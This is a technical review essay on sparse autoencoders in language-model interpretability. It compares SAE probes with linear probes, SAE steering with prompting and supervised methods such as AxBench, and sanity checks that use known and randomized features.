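On prompts like those in training, the probe lost at most 0.0024 AUROC. Out of distribution, it lost 0.048 with the original SAEs and 0.039 with the fine-tuned ones. The SAEs were evidently discarding information that helps with unfamiliar prompts, and fine-tuning them on chat data recovered less than a fifth of the loss. Bricken and colleagues had seen a similar effect. Where their SAE probes trailed, they closed the gap by adding the part of the activations that the SAE had failed to reconstruct.

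These results suggest the SAEs themselves were imperfect, but they don't show that anyone knows how to train better ones. Smith and colleagues wrote that it is extremely hard to tell fundamental problems from fixable ones. DeepMind's team nevertheless gave SAE research a lower priority. They said the probing result alone would not have been enough, but other groups had also reported disappointing results, including in steering.

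### A toolkit tested on 113 tasks

A single task might happen to suit linear probes. At about the same time, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAE probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball and whether one sentence follows from another. Their work wasn't fully independent of DeepMind's, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both studies and both mainly used Gemma 2 9B.

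Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner who trains several probes and keeps the one with the best validation score. The practitioner starts with five baseline methods, including logistic regression (a standard linear probe) and small neural networks, and tries ten settings for each. The researchers then added SAE probes to this toolkit and measured the change:

Δ = AUROC(best of baselines and SAE probes) − AUROC(best of baselines)

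Both scores come from test data, but "best" means best on validation data. Δ can therefore be negative if an SAE probe does well on validation by luck and displaces a baseline that would have done better on the test. Each SAE probe used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples.

With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was the best on validation for 14 of the 113 tasks, and having SAE probes available slightly lowered the average test score. This was no surprise, since a linear probe with a thousand examples needs little help. The researchers therefore created four harder conditions in which they thought the latents might be an advantage:

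- They cut the number of training examples, to as few as two.
- They varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%.
- They gave up to half the training examples the wrong label.
- They changed the kind of prompt between training and test on eight tasks, for example by translating it.

SAE probes brought no average improvement in any of the four conditions. For wrong labels and changed prompts, the researchers compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression, because results on validation data would have predicted test performance poorly.

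The toolkit design may be slightly unfair to SAEs because, as the researchers acknowledge, adding more SAE probes makes it more likely that one will get a lucky validation score. But the best SAE probe also lost in a direct comparison with the best baseline. The researchers had also used test scores to choose which SAEs and how many latents to use, a small leak that would tend to favour the SAE probes.

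One of the changed-prompt tasks shows how an SAE probe can fail. A latent for living rooms detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, but its AUROC was 0.64 after the researchers translated the test prompts into French. It didn't activate at all on the French phrase alone. Bricken and colleagues had found the opposite with translated prompts, although their SAE had been trained on a lot of extra text about its subject.

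Kantamneni and colleagues also checked whether misleading latents were to blame. They had an AI model rank the latents of three weak probes by relevance, then dropped the least relevant ones. This raised the score on two of the tasks by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the probes had lost when the prompts changed. At least on these tasks, misleading latents were not the main reason for the failure.

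### How pooling helped and a better baseline caught up

Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token of each prompt, so a defender of SAEs could object that they left out the max-pooling that had worked for Anthropic. They tested max-pooling themselves on a random sample of their tasks. SAE probes beat the baselines 2.2% of the time using only the last token and 19.6% of the time with max-pooling.

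In that comparison, the SAE probe could use the whole prompt, while the baseline used only the last token. Bricken and colleagues had max-pooled their baseline too, but max-pooling works badly for ordinary activations because a single number in an activation vector usually has no meaning of its own. A latent is supposed to mean something, so its highest value in a prompt is informative.

Kantamneni and colleagues therefore built a baseline that learns which tokens to use. For a prompt with activations x₁ to x_T, its score is

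Σₜ aₜ (xₜ·v), where aₜ = exp(xₜ·q) / Σₛ exp(xₛ·q)

Training adjusts the vector q, which determines how much weight aₜ each token gets, and the vector v, which determines what the probe detects in each token. The researchers then used validation data to choose between the last token and the whole prompt for both the SAE probes and the baselines, and the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%.

All these percentages are based on few wins. The paper describes a sample of 60 tasks, but the figures fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, so some tasks were probably left out of the count. On that reading, the better baseline reduced the SAE probes' wins with pooling from nine to four. That is still more than the one win they had before pooling, but too few to recommend them in general.

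A defender could still object that the new baseline learned how to weight the tokens, while the SAE probe had to take the maximum across them. Bricken and colleagues had suggested that learned weighting might help both kinds of probe.

Gallifant and colleagues had reported in 2025 that SAE probes beat baselines on safety-related tasks. They pooled the latents across tokens, turned each into an on-or-off value and used the whole dictionary, but their baselines were given only one token. Kantamneni and colleagues tried on-or-off values with 128 latents and got worse results than without them. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, points out that both groups examined pooling, so pooling alone can't explain why they disagree. Finding the cause would require testing both approaches with the same model, data,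 choice of latents and classifier.

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by Subhash and Josh, the 113-task study's two lead authors, reports that good early results for SAEs repeatedly misled them, then faded when they found a stronger baseline. They "really wanted SAEs to win", so they are unlikely to have given up on repairs quickly.

### Whether a perfect SAE would pass

In the discussion below that post, a reader raised a more fundamental objection, arguing that even an ideal SAE might lose on the 113 tasks. Such an SAE would find every concept the model represents at a layer, give each its own latent and rebuild the activations without error. Researchers would find it extremely valuable for working out how the model computes its answers.

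Part of the argument concerns layer 20, which Kantamneni and colleagues used for every task because the baselines did best there on average. If the model represents a concept clearly at layer 12 but not at layer 20, even an ideal SAE for layer 20 has no latent for it, while a linear probe can still detect it by combining many weak signals. The reader also suggested that the model may not represent some concepts clearly at any layer, and that others may combine too many simpler ones for a probe with few latents.

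One author replied that the results matter little to people who only want SAEs to discover unknown concepts. But an SAE that faithfully captures the model's own concepts, and not the ones people want to detect, would be much less useful in practice. The reader returned to the point about layers and proposed letting every method choose from a range. The author would be surprised if this made a big difference, but agreed that using a single layer "favours probes somewhat over SAEs, so fair point".

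The objection limits what the test can show. If a probe on an ideal SAE could still lose to an ordinary probe, then losing is weak evidence that an SAE has failed to find the model's concepts. But the objection doesn't support the claim that SAE probes make better detectors, which is what both studies set out to test. It also can't explain the whole loss at DeepMind. An ideal SAE would have reconstructed the activations perfectly, so a probe on the reconstruction would have matched the ordinary probe.

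A reader of the DeepMind report suggested using SAE latents to predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request. This test would suit SAEs better because a linear probe learns the concept defined by people's labels, whereas an SAE may have found the model's own, slightly different version of harmful intent.

### Different SAEs, different layers

Kantamneni and colleagues had already compared eight SAE designs, released between October 2023 and December 2024, on a smaller Gemma model. The newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. SAE probes on Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's open model, did no better than the baselines either.

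*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues more specifically that most publicly available SAEs are trained with too low an L0, the average number of latents active at once. Researchers had mostly treated the choice of L0 as a matter of preference.

To test this, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso created artificial activations from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly, but one with an L0 of 5 blended features that tend to occur together. The blended SAE's reconstruction error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the correct dictionary and the same L0. Because training minimizes this error, it favors blended features over the correct ones when too few latents are active.

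They also found a sign of a badly wrong L0 that doesn't depend on probing scores. When latents blend features, their directions in the dictionary become more alike. In SAEs for two small language models, this similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and scores on Kantamneni and colleagues' benchmark peaked near the same L0. The sign is better for ruling out a badly wrong L0 than for finding the ideal one, but it gives the complaint some independent support.

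The complaint affects some of the negative results more than others. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that SAEs with more active latents made better probes, so for most of their Gemma experiments they had already made part of this repair by using the highest L0 available for each dictionary size. But the SAE in their changed-prompt test had an L0 of 114, and the one for Llama had an L0 of 55. Those two results would be the best to repeat, although the right L0 may differ for these larger models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared their SAEs with one another, not with linear probes, so they don't show that a better L0 closes the gap.

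The gap remains in later tests. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a type of SAE that clearly beats older ones on another benchmark, SAEBench, but only marginally on the 113 tasks. The paper tests layers 12 and 20, but with only 40 or 80 active latents, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso would probably consider too few. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) tries combinations of layers when training linear probes to detect sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The probe on SAE latents was less accurate than the one on ordinary activations, though easier to interpret. The gap appears even on artificial data with known features, where *SynthSAEBench* (2026) reports an accuracy score (F1) of 0.974 for linear probes and about 0.88 for the best SAE.

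None of these tests combines a separate choice of layer for every probe on each of the 113 tasks with SAEs that have an L0 near 200. Gemma Scope already includes SAEs for every layer, so researchers could test the choice of layer without training new ones, though they might need to train some to get an L0 near 200. Linear probes would need the same choice of layers.

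## Steering with sparse autoencoders: whether the repaired method is still the same method

Defenders of SAE probes mostly asked for better-trained SAEs. In the argument over steering, researchers replied mainly by keeping the same SAEs and changing how they chose latents. Some of these changes helped, but one of the most successful relies on labelled data, which SAEs were meant to make unnecessary.

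SAE steering became famous in May 2024, when Anthropic briefly let the public talk to Golden Gate Claude. Researchers had increased the activation of a single latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model brought the bridge into its answers on almost any subject. The demonstration encouraged the hope that an SAE's dictionary contains directions that reliably control a model, and that training finds these directions without anyone having to collect examples of each concept. But a prompt can also get a model to talk about a bridge, and Anthropic hadn't compared steering with prompting.

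### The AxBench result

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made that comparison on a large scale in *AXBENCH*. They steered the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter chat versions of Gemma 2 at two layers each, using SAEs from Gemma Scope. For their concepts, they sampled 500 latent descriptions per layer from Neuronpedia, a website where a language model describes each latent after seeing texts that activate it. To steer towards a concept, they added the direction of the latent with that description. Every concept therefore came with a latent that supposedly represented it, which should have favoured the SAEs.

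The supervised methods got 144 training examples per concept, half of which contained the concept. Difference-in-means subtracts the average activation on examples without the concept from the average on examples with it, and uses the result as a steering direction. ReFT-r1, introduced in the same paper, learns one direction that is used both to detect the concept and to produce it. LoRA fine-tunes the model by training small matrices added to its weights, while LoReFT trains small edits to its activations. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote an instruction telling Gemma to include the concept.

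Each steered model then answered ten ordinary instructions per concept. Another language model gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (C), following the instruction (I) and fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The score is zero if any of the three is zero, so an answer that praises the bridge but ignores the question scores zero. The team tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, picked the one that scored best on five of the instructions, and reported its score on the other five.

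| Method | Needs labelled examples | 9B model, layer 20 | 9B model, layer 31 | Average, both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | No | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Yes | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.741 |
| LoRA | Yes | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Yes | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | Yes | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| SAE | No | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labels | Yes | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.157 |

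Prompting won easily, and it doesn't need labelled examples either. The SAEs also lost to difference-in-means, though only narrowly at layer 31.

The last row matters most for the later argument. Wu and colleagues had already tried using labels to help the SAEs, by picking the latent that best separated training examples with the concept from those without it. This raised the SAEs' average AUROC for detecting concepts from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. A linear probe also detected concepts well, with an AUROC of 0.940, but its direction scored only 0.098 for steering.

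Wu and colleagues conceded that poor descriptions were partly to blame. Neuronpedia's descriptions tend to focus on particular words and miss more abstract concepts. If a latent's description is wrong, the latent can fail the test even though it steers well towards something else.

### Detecting a concept and producing it

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) proposed a different diagnosis. They argued that people had been steering with the wrong latents, ones that mainly respond to a concept in the text the model reads rather than ones that mainly make the model write about it.

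They start by listing the 20 tokens that a latent's direction promotes most when they apply the model's final step, which turns activations into scores for tokens, directly to it. The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the latent that are also on this list. For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and turn the latent up by a large factor. They then take the listed token that the model now ranks highest and compute

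P = (1 − r/|V|) p

where r is the token's rank among the |V| tokens in the vocabulary and p is its probability. The output score is P with the latent turned up minus P without it.

One latent in layer 8 of a Gemma model activates on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Moderate steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from the word "primary". Another latent, in layer 22, has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. With the right amount of steering, the model wrote about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. Anyone choosing latents by the texts that activate them would have understood the first latent and probably overlooked the second.

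Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents in every layer of both Gemma models and found few with both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were high in early layers and output scores in late ones. This may explain why labels hadn't helped in AxBench, since Wu and colleagues had used them to find the latents best at detection.

Their first test of the output score is somewhat circular, because it counts a steering attempt as successful when the model writes tokens from the same list of 20. The AxBench test doesn't have this problem. They reran it on the 9B model, first with all the latents and then with only those that had an output score of at least 0.1:

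| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as published in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without the filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with the filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as published in AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting, as published in AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, comparing the third row with the first. But much of that improvement appeared before they had filtered anything. At layer 31, 0.247 of the 0.330 increase in score came from running the experiment again. They suggest that they may have drawn different instructions, since the AxBench team hadn't released its own, or that the language model doing the scoring is unstable.

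Either explanation could also apply to the baseline scores, which Arad and colleagues copied from AxBench. Rerunning the SAEs without any repair nearly tripled their score, and nobody knows what a rerun would do to ReFT-r1's. So the claim that filtered SAEs beat ReFT-r1 at layer 31 is weak. At layer 20 they reached 87% of ReFT-r1's score (the paper's figure of 90.7% is relative to LoRA). The filter's effect within the rerun is better evidence, since it raised the SAE score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31.

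### Which concepts the average covers

The filter also changes which concepts are averaged. If the first latent for a concept is poor, the filter discards it without searching for a better one, and the concept drops out of the average, whereas the baselines' published averages still cover all the concepts.

In an invented example, an SAE scores 0.8 at steering towards each of 50 concepts and 0.1 on each of another 450. Its average is 0.17, about what AxBench reported. A filter that keeps only the 50 good latents raises the average to 0.8 without changing the SAE. Both averages are correct, but 0.17 is the relevant one if you already have a concept in mind, while 0.8 is relevant if you are happy to use whichever concepts the SAE steers towards well.

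A fair comparison of the filtered SAEs with ReFT-r1 or prompting would have to score those methods on only the concepts that remain after filtering. ReFT-r1 and prompting might also do better on these concepts, if concepts that are easy for one method are easy for others.

Still, the output score needs no labelled examples and only one short run of the model per latent. Arad and colleagues' repair is therefore as unsupervised as the original method, and it improves SAE steering, at least for the concepts that remain.

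### Steering without understanding

A later filter works better but raises the question of why anyone would use an SAE. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs of five designs on three language models. They used AxBench's scoring to measure how well each SAE steered. To measure how interpretable its latents were, they had a language model describe each latent from examples and then predict which new texts would activate it.

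The more interpretable SAEs were only slightly better at steering. Kendall's rank correlation between interpretability and steering performance was about 0.30, where 1 means the two rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better at steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The team then chose latents by how much they change the model's confidence in its next token. Their measure is

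C = −(1/k) Σ log pⱼ

where the sum runs over the k most probable next tokens. They turn up a latent, see how far C moves, and prefer the latents that move it a lot in either direction. This also needs no labels. Steering scores were on average 52.52% higher than with the output score. Among latents chosen this way, however, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to about zero.

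People usually steer with an SAE because they know what concept they are amplifying. Wang and colleagues' filter selects latents without regard to whether anyone can describe them, and it works better than one based on the tokens the latents promote. If the latents that steer best are no easier to understand than the rest, an SAE is only a large collection of directions to try and loses its main advantage over other collections. The evidence that they are no easier to understand depends on one automatic measure of interpretability, which may miss latents that a person would find clear.

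### The partial rebuttal

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, present their work as a "partial rebuttal" of AxBench. Their full title adds that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, although their abstract only puts them close to LoRA. They replaced Neuronpedia's automatic descriptions with labels that people had written, in four steps:

1. They ran Gemma 2 9B on posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball".
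2. For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and treated a share above some threshold as a prediction that the post has a certain tag.
3. They scored how well each latent's predictions matched each tag.
4. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with a very low output score, then kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag.

The matching score is a version of F1, which balances missed posts against false alarms:

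2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN), where w = (1 − π₀)π / (π₀(1 − π))

TP counts the tagged posts that the latent fires on, FP the untagged posts that it fires on, and FN the tagged posts that it misses. π is the share of posts with the tag, and π₀ is a setting. The two researchers settled on π₀ = 0.001, which penalizes false alarms heavily. For a tag on 1% of posts, w is about 10, so a false alarm counts about ten times as much as a miss. A latent that fires on only half the baseball posts but almost never on other posts scores well.

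Jørgensen and Hansen steered by fixing the latent at a chosen value, and selected the best of 20 values separately for each pair. They say AxBench instead used one strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues write in AxBench that they chose the strength separately for every concept. Choosing it separately therefore probably doesn't explain the gain, though Jørgensen and Hansen did search more finely and with more instructions.

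On several forums, the selected latents did about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. The result doesn't seem to come from overfitting, because the pair developed their method on one layer and seven forums, then also tried it on another layer and four more forums. Clearer labels don't fully explain it either, because the selected latents still steered better than random ones when the pair went back to the Neuronpedia descriptions.

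More surprisingly, leaving out the output score made little difference. Arad and colleagues' explanation suggests that matching latents to tags would find latents that detect a topic, many of which don't steer. AxBench had also found that choosing latents with labels didn't help. The results may differ because AxBench needed a latent for every concept on its list, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches from a dictionary of 131,000 latents. A latent that matches a topic almost perfectly may well both detect the topic and steer the output towards it, even if most latents don't do both.

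This repair changes the list of concepts even more than Arad and colleagues' filter does. AxBench drew its concepts at random from the dictionary's descriptions, while Jørgensen and Hansen selected theirs with their pipeline, keeping those with the highest confidence. Their result is good evidence that some latents steer well, but it is little evidence of how well steering works when someone needs a particular concept that isn't among the best 50.

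They also report that they couldn't steer Llama 3.1 8B well with a different collection of SAEs. This could be a problem with those SAEs or with the settings, or the method may work less generally than it first appeared.

### The Eiffel Tower

In an open attempt to reproduce Golden Gate Claude, an experimenter worked carefully on steering Llama 3.1 8B Instruct toward one concept, the Eiffel Tower. The experimenter searched Neuronpedia for a matching latent and read the texts that activated it. Adding the latent's direction to the layer's activations worked only within a narrow range of strengths, at around half the activations' typical size. Weaker steering did nothing, and stronger steering produced gibberish.

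At the best strength, the steered model scored 0.44 on AxBench's scale over 400 instructions. Without steering, the same model scored 1.67 when a system prompt told it to mention the Eiffel Tower. Holding the latent at a constant value and penalizing repeated words both helped. Steering eight Eiffel Tower latents at once was barely better than steering one.

The score of 0.44 is well above AxBench's average for SAEs, but the model, the SAE and the scoring model were all different, and the test covered only one concept, a famous landmark. The comparison with prompting is more useful because both scores come from the same set-up. A prompt of a couple of sentences scored almost four times as high as SAE steering, even with a hand-picked latent and a carefully tuned strength.

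### Who supplies the labels, and who gets them

An AxBench co-author returned to the dispute in 2026, after Jørgensen and Hansen's paper came out. He argued that SAE researchers call their work unsupervised but supervise it indirectly, by adjusting the set-up until the latents look right and choosing training text that suits the task they have in mind. He also thought SAEs were poor value, estimating that the computing for Gemma Scope alone would cost more than $200,000, when people could train a huge number of small supervised models for less. He has a stake in the dispute because he helped invent ReFT-r1, the supervised method that did best among the steering directions in AxBench.

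His point about cost is hard to dismiss. Wu and colleagues estimate that one training example costs less than $0.00006. At that rate, 144 examples for each of 16,000 concepts would cost less than $140, not counting the compute needed to learn the directions. But somebody has to name the 16,000 concepts first, and when Wu and colleagues built a supervised dictionary of that size, they took the names from Gemma Scope's latents. The SAE was useful there because it supplied the concepts to look for, which labelled examples could not have done.

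A defender of SAEs can also point out that Jørgensen and Hansen used labels only to choose among directions that the SAE had learned without any. That makes their finding more interesting than if they had trained directions on the tags, but it makes little practical difference to someone who just wants to steer a model. If you have 50 posts about baseball and plenty about other things, you can get a baseball direction without an SAE by subtracting one average from another.

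The obvious experiment is therefore to give difference-in-means and ReFT-r1 the same Stack Exchange posts and test them on the same tags. Jørgensen and Hansen instead took those methods' scores from AxBench, as Arad and colleagues had. So in both papers a repaired SAE is compared with baselines that nobody had retuned or given the new concepts, the same weakness that invalidated many published gains in other fields. The exception is prompting, which Jørgensen and Hansen reran with the new labels. Its scores also rose, perhaps because "baseball" is an easier instruction to follow than a typical Neuronpedia description, and it remained ahead.

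Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, did give both sides the same data. The experiments used pairs of prompts that were identical except that one included an instruction, such as to answer in JSON, a format for structured data. For the SAE, Xie looked for latents that were among the most active only when the instruction was there. The rival method averaged the difference in activations across the pairs. Both then steered Gemma 2 9B on prompts without the instruction:

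| Task | Average difference (%) | Best single latent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in JSON | 97.56 | 43.90 |
| Answer in lower case | 95.56 | 92.22 |

Adding the word "JSON" to the end of the prompt got 67.07%, also better than the latent. On the lower-case task, however, both kinds of steering beat the written instruction, which got 80.00%. The two latents that worked for lower case had unrelated Neuronpedia descriptions, so nobody would have thought to try them without the paired prompts. Xie also reports that SAE steering beat the average difference on mathematical reasoning, where it made the model work step by step, though each of these experiments was a single run.

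### Which claim the repairs rescued

The evidence supports a weaker form of the first hope than the Golden Gate demonstration suggested. Gemma Scope's dictionaries contain some directions that steer well, but AxBench averaged their scores with those of many that don't. Wu and colleagues' conclusion that SAEs can't compete is too strong if it means that no latent steers well. It still holds for someone who picks a latent because its description matches a concept and expects it to work.

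The evidence for the second hope is weaker. The filters that Arad and colleagues and Wang and colleagues propose need no labels, but they find latents that have some effect, not the latent for the concept you want. Finding that latent takes either labelled data or automatic descriptions, and the automatic descriptions are what made the SAEs perform poorly in AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen show that labelled data can work, but their method is a supervised search through an unsupervised dictionary, so it should be compared with other methods that use the same labels.

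Neither hope covers the practical claim that SAEs are a good way to control a model. On AxBench's task of working a concept into an answer, prompting has beaten every repaired version so far. Jørgensen and Hansen accept this, and describe steering as a controlled way of damaging the model that is unlikely to be much use in products. They see its value in research, as a check on labels. If turning up a latent labelled "baseball" makes the model write about baseball, the label is probably right and not just an accident of the texts used to find it. Losing to prompting doesn't count against this use of SAE steering, which is reasonable but isn't what AxBench was designed to test.

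## Tests with known answers and tests against random versions

In the disputes over probing and steering, nobody knew how well a perfectly trained SAE should have done, so a low score could reflect a flaw in the method or in how it was carried out. Scientists in other fields use controls to separate the two. A positive control tests a case with a known answer, where a working method must succeed, as with the known pulses in Franklin's account of gravitational-wave detectors. A negative control tests a version that cannot have learned anything, where a sound measure must give a low score. Researchers have now run both kinds on SAEs, but the controls are open to some of the same complaints as the experiments they check.

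### The precedent of saliency maps

A saliency map shows which parts of an image most affected a classifier's decision. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues tested several ways of making these maps by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. If a map explains what the network has learned, randomizing the weights should change it. Maps based on plain gradients did change, but those from guided backpropagation barely did and still traced the outlines of objects, much as a simple edge detector would.

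Two groups replied that the test's design had produced part of this effect. In 2021 Yona and Greenfeld argued that the choice of task had confounded the results. For example, if the object a network is trained to detect is also the most prominent shape in the picture, maps for a trained and an untrained network may look alike whatever method produces them. Using simple tasks of their own, they showed that some of the original conclusions could be artefacts of the original tasks.

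In 2023 Binder and colleagues pointed out that randomizing a network from the top layer down leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. The parts of those layers that respond strongly to an image tend to keep a strong effect on the output even when everything above them is random, so a correct map should change only partly. Binder and colleagues also showed that uninformative, noise-like maps score very well on the test, because any change in a map improves its score.

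Neither reply shows that guided backpropagation explains a network's decisions. But a "random" version can keep some of the structure that a measure responds to. The controls for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have the same problem.

### 3,200 known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of control. For the positive control, they made artificial activations, each a list of 100 numbers, by adding up about 20 features at a time from a set of 3,200 known features with random directions. Every SAE had 3,200 latents and an L0 (the average number of active latents) of 20, so both settings matched the artificial data.

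They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the feature's, where 1 means the same direction. A random direction would be very unlikely to meet this threshold, since the closest of 3,200 random directions would typically reach only about 0.35.

In one version of the test, all features were equally common. In the other, their frequencies ranged from about 6% of inputs down to three in a million, to resemble real SAEs, which have a few common latents and many rare ones. The four designs differ mainly in how they limit the number of active latents. TopK keeps the 20 strongest for every input. BatchTopK keeps the strongest across a batch, so some inputs get more than 20 and others fewer. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka adds nested dictionaries to BatchTopK.

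| Design | Features recovered, equal frequencies (%) | Features recovered, realistic frequencies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9 | 43 |
| BatchTopK | 0.1 | 9 |
| JumpReLU | 0.1 | 7 |
| Matryoshka | 0.03 | 7 to 9 |

The team also measured explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that an SAE reproduces. With equal feature frequencies, BatchTopK and JumpReLU scored about 0.67 while recovering only three of 3,200 features. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well using the wrong features.

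### The variant in the appendix

Korznikov and colleagues reported in the first abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, from February 2026, that SAEs recover only 9% of true features and "fail at their core task". The 9% was BatchTopK's score, and TopK's results were in an appendix. In the revised abstract, on the ICML 2026 website, they report that three of the four designs recover 7% to 9%, and conclude only that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the true features. The revision is fairer to their data, because they had first blamed SAEs in general for a failure that one design largely avoided.

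When all the features are equally common, a defender would be right to say that the team tested the wrong variant. TopK and BatchTopK have the same kind of encoder and decoder, so BatchTopK could have represented the correct dictionary, but training didn't find it. That looks more like a failure of training than of the underlying idea, although training this badly on easy data is also a flaw in the design. Defenders could also cite this result in the earlier disputes, because most of the probing and steering experiments used JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope.

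The reply is weaker when features have realistic frequencies, because TopK then recovers only 43% of them. But that figure makes TopK look worse than it is, because all the designs recovered mainly the most common features. If TopK found exactly the most common 43%, those features account for over 98% of all feature activity, calculated from the stated frequencies, compared with about 60% for BatchTopK's 9%. The features that TopK missed each appear in fewer than one input in a thousand. Missing them would hardly matter for rebuilding activations, but it would matter a great deal to someone looking for a rare and dangerous concept.

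Korznikov and colleagues give another reason to doubt that TopK solves the problem. On activations from a real language model, partly random TopK SAEs scored about as well as fully trained ones, and they concluded that TopK's success was an artefact of the simplified test. Another possible explanation is that TopK finds real features in the language model too, but the scores can't distinguish them from partly random ones.

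### Partly random SAEs

For their negative control, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on activations from 500 million tokens of text, mainly at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They compared each one with three baselines:

- In the frozen-decoder version, each latent keeps a random direction while the encoder learns when it should fire.
- In the soft-frozen version, the directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.
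- In the frozen-encoder version, the pattern that each latent responds to stays random, while training adjusts its threshold and direction.

The table gives results for BatchTopK with an L0 of 160. The probing columns show the accuracy of a linear probe that uses only the best one or five latents, and guessing would score 0.5. For causal editing, the team altered latents to change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, and checked whether related facts stayed the same.

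| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

They also tested a language model's descriptions of 200 latents from each SAE, much as Wang and colleagues had. Predictions of when a latent would fire, based on its description, were 90% accurate for the trained SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one.

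In the first abstract, the team wrote that the baselines "match" trained SAEs. This is true only if you choose a different baseline for each measure. The frozen decoder comes close to the trained SAE at probing with one latent but is far behind at editing. The soft-frozen decoder matches it at editing but is far behind at probing with five latents. The team also tried two ways of drawing the random values and reported the better one for each baseline, so the trained SAE was compared with the best of several attempts.

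The results for other layers and models are harder to interpret. The editing score is the average of how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing gets 0.5. The trained SAEs scored 0.51 at layer 19 and 0.53 on Llama 3 8B. Editing barely worked with any version in either case, so a near tie is not evidence about what the SAEs had learned. At layer 19, however, the trained SAEs were better than nine of the ten baselines at probing with one latent, according to significance tests in the revised version of the paper.

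### How much the controls had learned

The soft-frozen SAE is also a poor negative control, because it can learn a lot. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value has turned by about 37 degrees, which can give it a similarity of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to where it started. A random direction in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions typically has a similarity of only about 0.02 with any given feature.

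Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has a probability of less than 10⁻³¹⁵ of lying within any latent's permitted range. So the soft-frozen SAE almost certainly can't represent that feature exactly, but a similarity of 0.6 may be enough for a good editing score.

The frozen decoder is random in a stricter sense, but its encoder can learn freely. The probing and description scores depend on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines, so the frozen encoder is a better negative control for them. It did worse, with an accuracy of 0.638 using one latent, and only about 30% of its latents had description scores above 0.7.

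Nobody seems to have published this objection as a direct reply to the paper, but it is close to Binder and colleagues' point about saliency maps. In both cases, the randomized version kept some of what the measure responds to.

A good score on single-latent probing is still little evidence that an SAE's directions are right, because an SAE with random directions scores within 0.03 of a trained one. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match any given concept by chance. They ask people who propose new SAEs to train the same three baselines (about 12 hours each on one GPU) and compare the new SAEs with these baselines on each measure separately.

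### Sparsity and training time

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that most SAEs have too low an L0. That can't explain the failures on 3,200 known features, because the L0 there was correct. It doesn't explain the results on Gemma 2 2B either. Korznikov and colleagues tried five L0 values from 80 to 320, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that about 200 was best for the same model. With an L0 of 225, a BatchTopK SAE with a frozen decoder and a fully trained one both scored 0.70 at probing with one latent.

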